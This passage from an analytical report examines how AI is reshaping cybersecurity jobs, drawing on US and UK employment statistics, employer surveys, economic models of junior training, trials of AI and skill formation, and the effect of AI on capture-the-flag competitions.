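The published 14.9% premium probably understates the difference between security postings that require AI skills and those that don't, because Lightcast's comparison group is all security postings, including those that require AI skills. How much of the difference comes from the skills is unknown.

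### Official employment and wage figures

US employment statistics show growth, but they end before most of the events in question. The table covers information security analysts and uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data reproduced by three websites. The May 2025 figures come from officeblues.pages.dev's *Information Security Analysts*, and the May 2024 figures come from bls-wages.pages.dev's *Information Security Analysts salary* and ResumeGeni's *Cybersecurity Analyst Salary Guide 2026* (2026).

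| | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 179,430 | 190,650 | +6.3% |
| Pay at the 10th percentile | $69,660 | $75,090 | +7.8% |
| Median pay | $124,910 | $129,180 | +3.4% |
| Pay at the 90th percentile | $186,420 | $199,850 | +7.2% |

Median pay rose slightly faster than consumer prices, which increased by about 2.4% over the same year. Pay near the bottom rose more than twice as fast as the median. Beginners may be earning more, but a drop in hiring of beginners could also raise this figure without anyone getting a raise, because the lowest-paid workers left in the survey would be more experienced.

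These statistics are a poor guide to penetration testing. The official classification puts penetration testers in a catch-all group of other computer occupations, so a collapse in their employment wouldn't appear here. The bureau also combines three years of employer surveys in each estimate, so any sudden change would show up late and look more gradual than it was.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects that employment of information security analysts will grow by 21% from 2025 to 2035, or 40,600 jobs. Its previous projection, as ResumeGeni notes, was 29% from 2024 to 2034. Despite the lower rate, the bureau expects the occupation to reach about the same size, a year later. Applying each rate to the employment count for its starting year gives about 231,000 jobs in both cases.

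In Britain, security companies' revenue has grown faster than their workforce. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) puts the industry's revenue at £14.7 billion, up 11%, and its workforce at the equivalent of 69,600 full-time jobs. Learning People, a training company, reports that the workforce grew by 3%, or about 2,300 jobs. Revenue per worker therefore rose by about 8%. Automation could have contributed, but so could higher prices or a shift from consulting to software, which needs fewer people for each pound of sales. The figures leave out security staff who work for banks, hospitals and other users of technology.

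A wider count that includes such staff suggests much faster growth. Fraser of Allander Institute's *The Cyber Security Industry in the UK and Scotland* (2026) reports, from official data, that the number of security professionals roughly quadrupled in the UK and rose tenfold in Scotland, whose share of the UK total went from 2% in 2021 to 9% in 2025. These figures don't fit together well, since a tenfold rise in Scotland and a fourfold rise in the UK would take a 2% share to only about 5%. Britain also introduced a separate occupational code for security professionals shortly before the period began, so some of the growth may be existing jobs that statisticians reclassified.

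In the latest UK government survey of security skills, published on 29 September 2026, 57% of businesses were not confident that they could do at least one of nine basic tasks themselves, such as setting up a firewall or removing malicious software (Heaton 2026, *Nine basic security tasks*). That was up from 49% a year earlier. Among large businesses, the share was 24%. Interviewers spoke to 982 businesses between August and October 2025, so the results cannot show the effects of the 2026 models.

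The survey did not test ability, and the researchers suggest that confidence may have fallen because several well-known British companies had suffered serious attacks. A firm can also need defenders without creating a job for one. In small firms, security is often part of an office manager's work, and at 47% of businesses the person in charge of security was not confident about handling an attack and had not outsourced that work. Few of these firms would advertise for a security specialist, so counts of job postings miss much of the shortage outside large organisations.

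### Causes other than AI

Over-hiring by technology companies after the pandemic is a strong alternative explanation for the weak American market. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, told CIO Dive that AI did not cause the slump in technology hiring but might be slowing the recovery. She was speaking about technology jobs in general, but many security jobs are with the same employers and depend on the same budgets. Over-hiring explains the low number of postings in 2024 better than it explains the jump in 2025, because overstaffed companies should not have been advertising more jobs.

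Interest rates have a similar weakness as an explanation. The US central bank raised them steeply in 2022 and 2023, which made it harder for companies to borrow and for start-ups to raise money. This fits the fall in security postings between 2023 and 2024. But the bank began cutting rates in late 2024, so borrowing costs explain the drop a year later less well.

There is also little sign that organisations are spending less on security overall. The British industry's revenue grew by 11%, and the AI companies and bounty programmes also spent more. Organisations may instead have moved money from staff to products. When Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders to choose up to three investment priorities for the next two years, 36% chose AI-powered defence and 25% chose people. If a company buys an AI product instead of hiring an analyst, "budget" and "AI" are not really separate causes of the decision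 not to hire.

Outsourcing and offshoring can reduce postings without reducing the amount of defensive work. A monitoring provider can share one team of analysts among many clients, each of which might otherwise have advertised several jobs. A job that moves from the US to an office like NCC Group's in Manila drops out of both the US and G7 counts. In an earlier report, CyberSN attributed part of the decline before 2025 to outside services, but no published series shows how many security jobs have moved abroad.

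Turnover among senior executives may also have disrupted recruitment. Postings for chief information security officers, who lead a company's security work, fell 38.9% in the first nine months of 2026 but rose 19.5% between the second and third quarters. Deidre Diamond, CyberSN's chief executive, told Zorz that turnover among other executives probably explains much of this, because companies put security posts on hold until new leaders set their priorities. Diamond offered no data on executive turnover, but a fall and partial recovery within months looks more like delayed hiring than permanent replacement by AI.

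US federal cuts probably had little to do with the fall in CyberSN's count. The government froze most civilian hiring in January 2025, and the national cyber defence agency, CISA, lost about a third of its staff that year. Yet CyberSN recorded its highest total in the same months. Contractors may have cut recruitment later as they lost government work, which could explain some of the fall in 2026.

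The cuts had a larger effect on competition for each job, because experienced federal staff entered the private market and could apply for the same posts as recent graduates. Students on the CyberCorps scholarship programme were in a worse position. The government pays for their security degrees on condition that they then work in the public sector, and those who don't must repay the money as a loan. Some graduates faced that debt because the agencies that were supposed to employ them had frozen hiring.

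## What employers and practitioners report

Falling job postings don't show why employers stopped advertising, and employers' answers vary widely between surveys. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda announced that 56% of the organisations it surveyed had made workforce reductions linked to AI (Mushegian, 2026, *How AI is reshaping the cybersecurity skills gap*). In March, only 16% reported lower headcount in SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026). SANS, a training company, ran its survey with GIAC, its certification arm.

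In two other surveys, ISC2 (2026), a professional body that certifies security staff, asked respondents how AI had changed their work, and Cisco asked security leaders where they planned to invest. The details of Barracuda's sample in the table come from *AI cuts entry-level cyber jobs in Australian firms* (Lagonsin, 2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Date | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
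| ISC2 | 856 security professionals who use AI at work | May 2026 | Certifications |
| SANS and GIAC | 947 people, mostly security leaders, with some recruiters | Presented in March 2026 | Training and certifications |
| Barracuda | 2,000 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with 100 to 2,000 employees | Published in October 2026, covering the previous 12 months | Security products |
| Cisco | 8,000 security leaders in 30 markets | May 2026 | Networking and security products |

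### Fewer jobs for beginners, and new ones

In ISC2's survey, 56% of respondents said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles, and 53% believed it was creating new entry-level opportunities. The two figures add up to 109%, so between 9% and 53% of respondents agreed with both statements.

Both statements can be true because neither is about the total number of jobs. Suppose a monitoring team that employed ten beginners to sort alerts now employs four for that work and two to check the conclusions of AI agents. Anyone on the team could truthfully agree with both statements, although the team has four fewer beginners. If it had hired eight checkers instead of two, they could still agree with both, but the team would have two more beginners than before.

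The new jobs may also require more than the old ones did. When Cisco asked which skills were hardest to find in entry-level candidates, 49% of leaders chose hands-on experience with AI agents, 48% chose technical depth and 45% chose human skills. Most practitioners also think beginners still need the basics. In ISC2's survey, 62% of respondents disagreed that AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills, while 26% agreed.

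Few of the people who answer such surveys are beginners. ISC2 questioned only professionals who already used AI at work, so it missed anyone who had failed to get a first job. In its much larger annual workforce study (ISC2, 2025), 5% of the 16,029 respondents were junior staff. The 56% figure therefore probably reflects mostly experienced people's opinions of the market for beginners.

### More time checking what AI produces

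In ISC2's survey, 63% of respondents said they had spent more time reviewing or validating AI output over the previous year, and 65% said they had spent more time deciding when to trust or act on its recommendations. These percentages don't show how much more time people spent. Someone who went from no checking to ten minutes a week counts the same as someone who now spends half of every day on it. Anyone who started using AI during the year was also almost certain to report an increase.

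AI can increase the time analysts spend checking while reducing their total work. An analyst who used to spend 30 minutes investigating an alert and now spends 10 minutes checking an AI agent's investigation does more checking but saves 20 minutes overall. In the SANS survey, 49% of organisations named less manual analysis among AI's main effects, which suggests that some are seeing such savings.

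ISC2 also asked about stress, and 48% of respondents said AI had reduced theirs, while 32% said AI had increased it. Of those with more stress, 74% spent more time validating AI output, compared with 57% of those with less. Checking may cause stress, or unreliable tools may cause both the stress and the extra checking. But most people whose stress fell were also checking more, so extra checking doesn't always make the job more stressful.

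The savings in labour seem smaller than the gains in speed. Cisco's *Relentless Defense* (2026), which gives fuller results from the survey of 8,000 leaders, reports separate figures for the 8% of organisations with the strongest defences and for the rest. Weighted by group size, these figures imply that about half of respondents said AI had made them more than 50% faster at detecting attacks, but only about a quarter said it had significantly reduced their operational burden. Time spent checking AI output and a rise in the number of attacks could each explain part of this difference. The comparison is rough because "more than 50%" and "significantly" are different standards.

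In ISC2's survey, 89% of respondents had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. One bad outcome is enough for a person to answer yes, so the figure doesn't measure how often the tools are wrong. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 220 recommendations is 89%. The result shows that someone needs to look for errors, but not how many people that takes.

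Staff also have a personal reason to check AI advice. Half of ISC2's respondents said their organisation holds the human decision-maker accountable when AI advice turns out badly, while 18% said responsibility was ambiguous or that nobody clearly had it. An employer that wants staff to check less would have to accept more errors or stop blaming staff for them.

ISC2's survey covers all kinds of security work, so it can't show how much of the extra checking concerns vulnerabilities. The increase in checking fits the experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which testers with AI gave reviewers almost three times as many candidate findings as testers without it.

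### What the SANS figures measure

SANS announced that AI was affecting team size and role structures at 74% of organisations, but its detailed results show that many of these effects were small (*The Evolving Cyber Workforce*, 2026).

| Effect of AI on the security team | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Slight | 31% |
| Moderate | 24% |
| Significant | 15% |
| Extreme | 4% |

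SANS acknowledges that this question measured the extent of the effect, not its direction, so the 74% could include teams that grew because of AI as well as teams that shrank.

The 16% figure comes from a separate question about AI's main effects, and one of SANS's charts gives it as 18%. Respondents could choose up to three effects, so some organisations that had cut posts may have chosen three others. The true share with cuts was therefore probably higher.

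SANS also asked which roles AI had affected. Security operations analysts came first, at 32%, followed by threat intelligence analysts, who study attackers and their methods, at 26%, and incident responders, at 22%. Penetration testers and red teamers came last of the eight roles, at 15%. In its text, SANS describes these figures as reductions, but its chart title refers to roles in which AI is changing the mix of tasks. The figures may therefore include analysts who kept their jobs but now supervise an agent instead of sorting alerts.

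SANS's other main finding is that 60% of organisations consider "not having the right staff" a bigger problem than "not enough staff", up from 52% a year earlier. SANS concludes that the industry should worry less about open positions and more about the skills of its current staff.

Asking organisations to choose between a shortage of staff and a shortage of skills can hide that they have both. In the same survey, 60% of organisations named lack of time due to workload as their greatest barrier to training, and 46% gave workload and understaffing as a cause of stress. If staff are too busy to train, understaffing is contributing to the skills shortage.

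ISC2's 2025 workforce study found a similar shift, with 59% of respondents reporting critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% in 2024. ISC2 also stopped publishing its estimate of how many more security professionals the world needs, yet only 34% of respondents said their organisation had the right number of security staff.

### Cuts that employers link to AI

In a Barracuda survey, 79% of respondents said that AI was affecting security roles or headcount (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike*). The threshold was low, because the question was "Has your security head count been impacted at all by AI?" The 56% that reported reductions were evenly divided between entry-level and more senior positions.

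Australian organisations reported more cuts, especially to entry-level roles. Lagonsin reports that 64% made some AI-linked reduction, 45% replaced or removed entry-level roles, and 33% replaced or removed more senior ones. If respondents counted only these two kinds of cuts, 31% cut only entry-level roles, 19% only more senior roles, and 14% both.

The headline of Information Age's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (2026) goes further than the data. The 45% would include an organisation that removed one of its five entry-level posts as well as one that removed all five. The article reports that the whole survey covered 16 countries, but only 200 Australians took part, so chance could move the 45% by about seven points either way even in a perfectly random sample.

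Barracuda's global figure also looks high beside an earlier survey. In ISC2's 2025 study, conducted that July and August, 24% of respondents reported security layoffs for any reason in the previous 12 months. The share was 18% at organisations with 100 to 499 employees, a size range that Barracuda also surveyed. Many of Barracuda's respondents probably counted posts left empty after resignations as AI-linked cuts, though such cuts could instead have grown this quickly as models improved. ISC2 found hiring freezes at 39% of organisations and budget cuts at 36%, so managers already had many unfilled posts that they could later attribute to AI.

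The next edition of ISC2's study, due around December 2026, should help settle this because ISC2 has tracked layoffs for several years. If the share reporting layoffs is still near 24%, most of the reductions in Barracuda's survey were probably not layoffs. A share near 50% would make Barracuda's result much more believable as a measure of layoffs.

Lack of work doesn't seem to have caused the reductions. Mushegian reports that 67% of respondents said their security teams were struggling to scale as the business grew, and that half said staff had to support growing digital operations without extra resources.

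### Investment in AI and in people

Among Cisco's leaders, 36% made AI-powered defence an investment priority, 32% chose faster detection and response, and 27% chose application security. People ranked below all three, at 25%.

These figures are shares of leaders, not of spending. More leaders prioritised AI than staff, but they could choose both, and a leader who left out staff may still spend most of the budget on salaries. The result therefore doesn't show that organisations are paying for AI by cutting staff.

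*Organisational complexity hurts cyber security* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Cisco asked the same leaders what would have made the biggest difference in their last security incident. Six in ten named an organisational obstacle, such as disconnected teams, scattered data or skills gaps, while about 40% wanted better technology. These answers cast some doubt on the leaders' priorities. An AI tool can search scattered data faster, but a team would still need permission to shut down a system that another department runs.

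Mzekandaba also notes that the survey was double-blind, which in market research normally means that respondents don't know who the sponsor is and the sponsor doesn't know who the respondents are. This gives respondents less reason to try to please Cisco, though Cisco still chose how to present their answers.

### Why the share of firms making cuts isn't a count of jobs

None of these surveys measures how many jobs disappeared. Suppose 100 firms employ ten security staff each. Over a year, 56 firms cut one post each and link the cut to AI, while the other 44 hire two people each. In a survey, 56% of firms would report AI-linked cuts, although total employment had risen from 1,000 to 1,032. If the other 44 firms hired nobody, employment would fall by 5.6%, or by 28% if the 56 firms halved their teams instead of cutting one post.

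Respondents also have to judge whether AI caused a staff cut. If a firm cuts its security budget and buys AI tools at the same time, a manager could reasonably blame either one. Some executives may prefer to credit AI because it makes the cut look like progress. Conversely, if AI makes everyone a little faster and the firm never replaces the next person who leaves, the manager may not think of AI as the cause.

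In CyberEdge's April 2026 press release, *Four in Five IT Security Pros Believe AI May Cost Them Their...*, 80% of security professionals expected AI to significantly reduce the number of people needed for their current roles. Of that group, 46% expected this within two years, which is about 37% of all respondents. These forecasts are evidence of worry, which could discourage people from joining the profession, but they are not evidence that employers have cut jobs.

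A reported skills gap helps survey sponsors that sell certifications, and reports that other companies are automating help those that sell automated tools. These interests can conflict within one survey. The sponsors of CyberEdge's *2026 Cyberthreat Defense Report* (2026) include ISC2, which needs people to keep joining the profession, and XBOW, whose automated tests compete with some of those people. Sponsors have most control over the headlines and which results they promote, so the exact questions and the less publicised answers are usually more informative.

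### Reported cuts and rising vacancies

Widespread cuts can coexist with rising vacancies. Some firms may be cutting jobs while others hire, or one firm may cut an alert analyst's job while looking for an AI security engineer.

Vacancies can rise while hiring falls, because the number open at any time is roughly the number of new posts each month multiplied by the months it takes to fill one. If employers open 100 posts a month and take three months to fill each, about 300 are open at any time. That rises to about 375 if they cut new posts to 75 a month but take five months to fill each. A shift from junior to senior recruitment could have this effect, because senior posts are slow to fill. SANS found that 55% of senior hires take six months or longer. Only 4% of organisations named entry-level posts as the hardest to fill, while 72% named posts that require at least five years of experience.

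It is less clear that this happened in 2026. The job site Indeed counted more security postings in the G7, but CyberSN counted far fewer in the US, so there may be no rise in US vacancies to explain. The rapid growth in senior-titled G7 postings fits SANS's finding that employers are looking for experienced people. It can also fit Barracuda's finding that cuts reached senior staff, but only if employers are replacing some experienced specialists with others. Junior-titled postings grew only slightly, too little to contradict the reported entry-level cuts.

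Indeed's figures also stop about halfway through the 12 months that Barracuda's respondents described. CyberSN's figures cover more of that period and fit the respondents' reported cuts better, but the decline they show began before the strongest models appeared.

Surveys of the wider technology workforce suggest that employers can cut junior jobs and still be short of staff. In Linux Foundation's *2026 State of Tech Talent Europe Report* (2026), 48% of organisations said they were understaffed in cybersecurity, while the net hiring effect for entry-level technical jobs was −3%. By contrast, Linux Foundation (2026) found that AI's net effect on hiring in 2025 was +26% across the organisations in its main survey. A net figure is more useful than the share of firms making cuts because it also counts firms that hired more, but these net figures cover all technical jobs, not just security.

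The surveys and job postings differ most on penetration testers. Organisations in the SANS survey named testers less often than any other role, yet American postings for them fell by nearly half in the first nine months of 2026. Timing may explain part of the gap, since SANS presented its results before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Many organisations also buy penetration tests from consultancies, so if AI replaces one of those tests, the client cancels a contract and has no staff cuts to report. Bounty hunters aren't on the client's staff either. Surveys of employers can therefore miss much of the effect on the people most exposed to cheap vulnerability discovery.

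## How future experts learn the work

The surveys and job postings suggest that some employers want fewer beginners. Hiring fewer of them does little immediate harm, because beginners contribute little at first. Any damage would show up in the 2030s as a shortage of the experts they would have become.

### What beginners learn from simple work

Most people enter security through work or practice that is simple by the standards of the field.

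| Route | What beginners do | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Alert triage | Sort warnings from monitoring tools into false alarms and possible intrusions | What normal activity looks like on a real network, and when to call for help |
| Routine scanning and testing | Run standard tools on a client's systems, check the results by hand and write them up | How to tell a real flaw from a false alarm and explain it to the client |
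| Small bounties | Look for minor flaws in public programmes | How to choose targets and convince a stranger that a flaw is real |
| Hacking competitions | Break into deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag" | Individual techniques in depth, and patience when nothing works |
| Degrees and certificates | Study networks, operating systems, programming and cryptography | General principles, and a credential to show employers |

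Agents can now do much of the work in the first four rows, but that work was valuable for more than its output. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues run a student competition programme at the University of Warwick. Their paper, *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), describes students who read machine code late into the night and fail for hours "before something clicks". They consider this the most reliable way anyone has learned the trade. An AI that supplies the answer after ten seconds removes those hours of failure.

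### The hollowing-out argument

The argument that AI will leave the profession short of experts has four steps. AI takes over the simple tasks, so firms hire fewer beginners. Fewer people then build up the judgement that comes from practice. Years later, there are too few experts to do the checking that AI's output still needs. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues more generally that today's productivity gains depend largely on people who developed their judgement before AI existed.

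There is strong evidence that AI can do the simple tasks, but weaker evidence that firms hire fewer beginners as a result. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. That study covers many occupations, and the figures for junior security jobs are less clear. Experiments on learning provide evidence about the third claim, and whether the last claim holds depends on how good AI becomes.

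A shortage of this kind would arrive late and take a long time to fix. Suppose a country has 1,000 experts, 50 leave each year, and 50 newly qualified people replace them. Becoming an expert takes ten years. In 2026 firms take on so few trainees that only ten people a year will qualify from 2036. The number of experts stays at 1,000 until 2036, then falls to about 680 by 2046 if 5% continue to leave each year. If employers notice the shortage in 2040 and start training more people, the first of the extra experts will qualify in 2050. These numbers are invented, but the delay is realistic, since the AI Security Institute's "expert" grade corresponds to at least ten years in the field.

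### How juniors paid for their training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to teach skills that employees can take to a competitor. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, explains that professional firms got around this by giving juniors routine work that clients would pay for. A law firm could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which covered the associate's salary and training. Security consultancies similarly billed clients for junior testers' routine scans. If software does the scans, consultancies lose the billable work that paid for juniors' training.

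Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this bargain. AI raises the floor, because a junior is useful only once they know enough to outperform it. It may also raise the ceiling, because a fully trained person who uses AI can produce more than before. The outcome depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

Expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained person / output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

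If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. If the ratio is below e, the firm has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can make the career path collapse.

A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose the firm keeps everything a junior produces during training, and the junior can leave at any time and sell what they know. To keep the junior, the firm has to teach just fast enough that staying pays as well as leaving, which means the junior's knowledge must grow at the rate of interest, r. If training is to last T years, the firm must therefore start by teaching the junior enough to produce e^(−rT) of an expert's output. The firm's total earnings, in today's money, are proportional to T × e^(−rT), because longer training gives it more years of work from a less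 productive junior. Earnings are highest when training lasts 1/r years, with the junior starting at 1/e, or 37%, of an expert's output.

If AI can replace only juniors who produce less than 37% of an expert's output, the firm can keep training as before. If AI can replace juniors who produce up to 60%, training lasts about half as long and the firm earns 17% less from it. The firm could still make up the difference if AI also made experts about 20% more productive. At 90%, the firm earns 74% less from training, and few firms would bother to train anyone.

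The ratio in penetration testing depends on what clients pay for. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the agent alone produced more findings than the average tester who used it, so on a simple count even experienced testers added nothing. But the agent got inside the internal network only when a tester directed it. A consultancy therefore has little reason to train juniors if it sells lists of findings, but it still has reason to train them if it sells realistic attacks. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the outcome as a race between the floor and the ceiling.

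### When one firm's saving is the profession's loss

Suppose a consultancy loses $50,000 on a trainee over two years, and the trainee becomes worth an extra $150,000 to the industry. If a competitor hires the trainee at full market pay, the consultancy gets none of that $150,000. It therefore saves money by not training anyone, which leaves the industry as a whole $100,000 worse off. The trainee would gladly pay for the training out of future earnings but has no savings, and a bank that lent the money would have no collateral to seize if the trainee defaulted.

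Ide shows that a profession can lose skill even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. In his model, each novice works for one expert and ends up with that expert's skill, because much of what experts know is hard to write down. The best experts train several novices each, so good practice spreads. When machines take over some of the novices' tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The rest work for weaker experts, learn less, and later pass on less to their own trainees.

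Output still rises at first, by 68% with Ide's illustrative numbers, because machines are better at the tasks they take over. But each expert then trains 1.2 novices instead of 1.7, and growth per period falls from 30% to about 10%. After three periods, output drops below what it would have been without the new machines. That is about 30 years if a period is a decade, as Ide's discount rate implies. The exact date means little, but a firm that looks only at the first few years would see nothing wrong.

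In the model, automation does not always harm training. Juniors lose no training when AI does tasks that teach nothing, such as pasting scan results into a report template. AI may also save senior staff so much supervision time that they take on more projects and need more juniors in total. This is unlikely if the AI is only slightly better than a novice, or if juniors' remaining tasks take up most of the supervisor's attention. New tasks that need many people, such as checking AI findings, would also help. An expert with fewer trainees may teach each of them better.

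There is some evidence that juniors learn by working near experts. Ide cites a study of software engineers at a large company, where younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Evidence that AI pushes juniors towards weaker mentors is still anecdotal. If this happened in security, graduates who would once have joined a leading consultancy would instead learn from the only IT person at a small firm.

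### How security students use an AI tutor

The largest study of security students with an AI tutor is *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026), from Arizona State University. It followed 309 students through a semester in 2025 and analysed 142,526 messages to a tutor built on GPT-4o. The tutor could see each student's files and commands, and was instructed to ask guiding questions instead of giving solutions. Students asked for a full solution in only 3.5% of messages.

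Just over half of the conversations had three messages or fewer, and students completed 94.6% of the challenges they discussed this way. In longer conversations, students who asked focused questions completed 90.7%, and students who mostly pasted in errors and waited for an explanation completed 87.5%. The gap between these two styles was under one percentage point in the first module and 14.3 points in the last, which covered attacks that corrupt a program's memory, but it was not statistically significant within any single module.

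This study can't show that focused questions cause success, because better students may also ask more focused questions. It also measured completed challenges, not what students could do alone afterwards. Most students who compared the tutor with human teaching assistants rated it worse at clearing up confusion (61%) and explaining concepts (58%). The tutor would probably handle hard material better today, since current models are much stronger than GPT-4o. A stronger model might help students more, but would also make it easier to finish the course without learning much.

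Other results from security teaching conflict. *CyberJustice Tutor* (2026) cites one study in which students who used ChatGPT without restrictions had lower exam scores, and another in which adding AI modules to security courses raised knowledge retention by 30%.

### Randomised trials of AI and skill

The closest trial to on-the-job learning comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors. The AI group scored 17% lower and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the company had no obvious reason to want this result.

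Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the AI | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it do everything | 39% | 19.5 min |
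| Started alone, then handed over more and more | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 24% | 31 min |

Each row describes only a few people, who chose their own approach, so the differences between rows are suggestive at best. The lowest score is still a warning for security work, where much of the job is finding out why something fails.

A larger trial found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write the essay, though only 9% of AI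 users used it mainly for writing.

The different instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for their performance. Shen and Tamkin told developers to finish as fast as they could. A junior who has to clear a queue of alerts by the end of a shift is in a situation more like the developers'.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a third large trial, involving about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on an exam without AI. Practice with AI can therefore mislead both learners and teachers, and a manager who judged trainees by their practice output would have promoted the group that did worse without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*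 (2026) found a smaller difference. People who could get cheap AI help with logic puzzles improved less than people with none, but the result was weak enough to be due to chance.

People still learn something about the code they produce with AI. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 programmers looked for planted errors in three kinds of code. They found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with AI, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They needed almost three times as long per error in unfamiliar code as in their own. This matters for anyone who hopes to start a career by checking AI findings, because validators nearly always work on somebody else's code.

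None of these trials followed people for years, and medicine offers only an analogy for security experts who stop practising. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found such growths in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4%. They were already trained, so the study suggests that people can lose existing skills as well as fail to develop new ones. But the study compared examinations before and after the change, and the patients in the two periods may have differed.

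Law offers another analogy, with the opposite result for experts. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which practice with an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps people need some expertise before they can learn from an AI's draft.

### Competitions stopped separating strong players from weak ones

Hacking competitions trained beginners and showed employers who was good. picoCTF, run by Carnegie Mellon University, is among the largest, with 14,286 participants in 2026. In March 2025, Anthropic entered its model Claude, which solved 32 of the 41 challenges and came 297th out of 10,460 teams. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later the scoreboard barely distinguished the top teams from one another.

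| Measure | 2021 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until some team first solved a hard challenge | 40 to 340 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71% to 92% | 100% |
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,000 to 5,150 | 0 |

Kearns and colleagues did not observe who used AI, but they make a good case that AI was the main cause. The challenges were about as difficult as before, and leaked answers would not explain why fast solutions appeared as soon as the competition opened.

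The evidence that people are learning less is weaker. Of the participants who returned for another year before AI tools were common, 84% improved their rank relative to the field, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. But newcomers were much stronger in 2026, so a returning student could learn as much as ever and still drop in rank. The later group was also nearly five times as large and probably less specialised.

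Some participants clearly did not understand what their tools were doing. Their agents found fake flags on the internet and submitted them as answers, and when the participants were disqualified for this, they complained to the organisers. A penetration tester who made the same mistake would report an invented vulnerability to a client.

AI can make a competition result on a CV weaker evidence of skill. Suppose 20% of applicants could do a job without AI. Before AI, 80% of them and 5% of the others could solve a certain hard challenge. An employer who saw the challenge on a CV could be 80% sure that the applicant was capable. If AI lets all of the capable applicants and 45% of the others solve it, the employer can be only 36% sure. Beginners without a job history lose the most because they have little else to show.

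Beginners also use competition results to track their own progress. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* argues that a newcomer who learns without AI now sees no progress on the scoreboard for a long time, because the only challenges that still separate teams are far too hard for a beginner. *the ctf scene is dead*, a blog post by a competitor on kabir.au, recommends that beginners use practice sites, where nobody has much reason to cheat.

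Contest organisers have tried several ways to deal with AI use. An organiser of the 2026 RITSEC competition describes on sylvie.fyi (2026) asking teams with suspicious results to explain how they had solved a challenge. Macaulay and colleagues report that the top team at the Swiss event Insomni'hack used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three included a game on a physical console and a task that required tricking the organisers in person. Shellphish (2026), a hacking team that runs a student contest, accepted AI use and had entrants build AI agents to compete for them. Macaulay and colleagues argue that organisers should first decide whether a contest exists to find the fastest solution or to develop human skill, because the rules on AI should depend on its purpose.

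The same reasoning applies to degrees and certificates. Employers can learn less about a candidate from coursework done at home than they used to, but about as much as before from a supervised exam without AI. Kearns and colleagues point to medicine, aviation and law, where candidates must demonstrate their reasoning under controlled conditions. Such exams cost more to run, and a test without AI doesn't measure how well someone supervises an agent, so employers would need tests with and without AI.

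### Why the missing experts might not matter

Beginners often learned little from routine work, though the hollowing-out argument assumes that people learn best from it. An analyst who closes the same false alarm 200 times learns little after the first few, and a junior tester may spend weeks running scans before seeing anything interesting. AI could give beginners better practice. A school can give each student a copy of a realistic company network, as Yu and colleagues did for their 40 testers. Students can then attack, break and reset it, which no client would allow on a live system.

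AI tutors are patient and available at any hour, and students in the Arizona State course named this availability as their main advantage over human assistants. Tutors can also be designed to teach instead of giving answers. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a randomised trial of one such tutor with 54 learners. The tutor withheld complete solutions and let people run and debug code, and it produced larger gains than an ordinary chatbot or a similar tutor without the coding tools. Each group had fewer than 20 people, but the result fits the larger trials, in which AI helped people who kept doing the thinking themselves.

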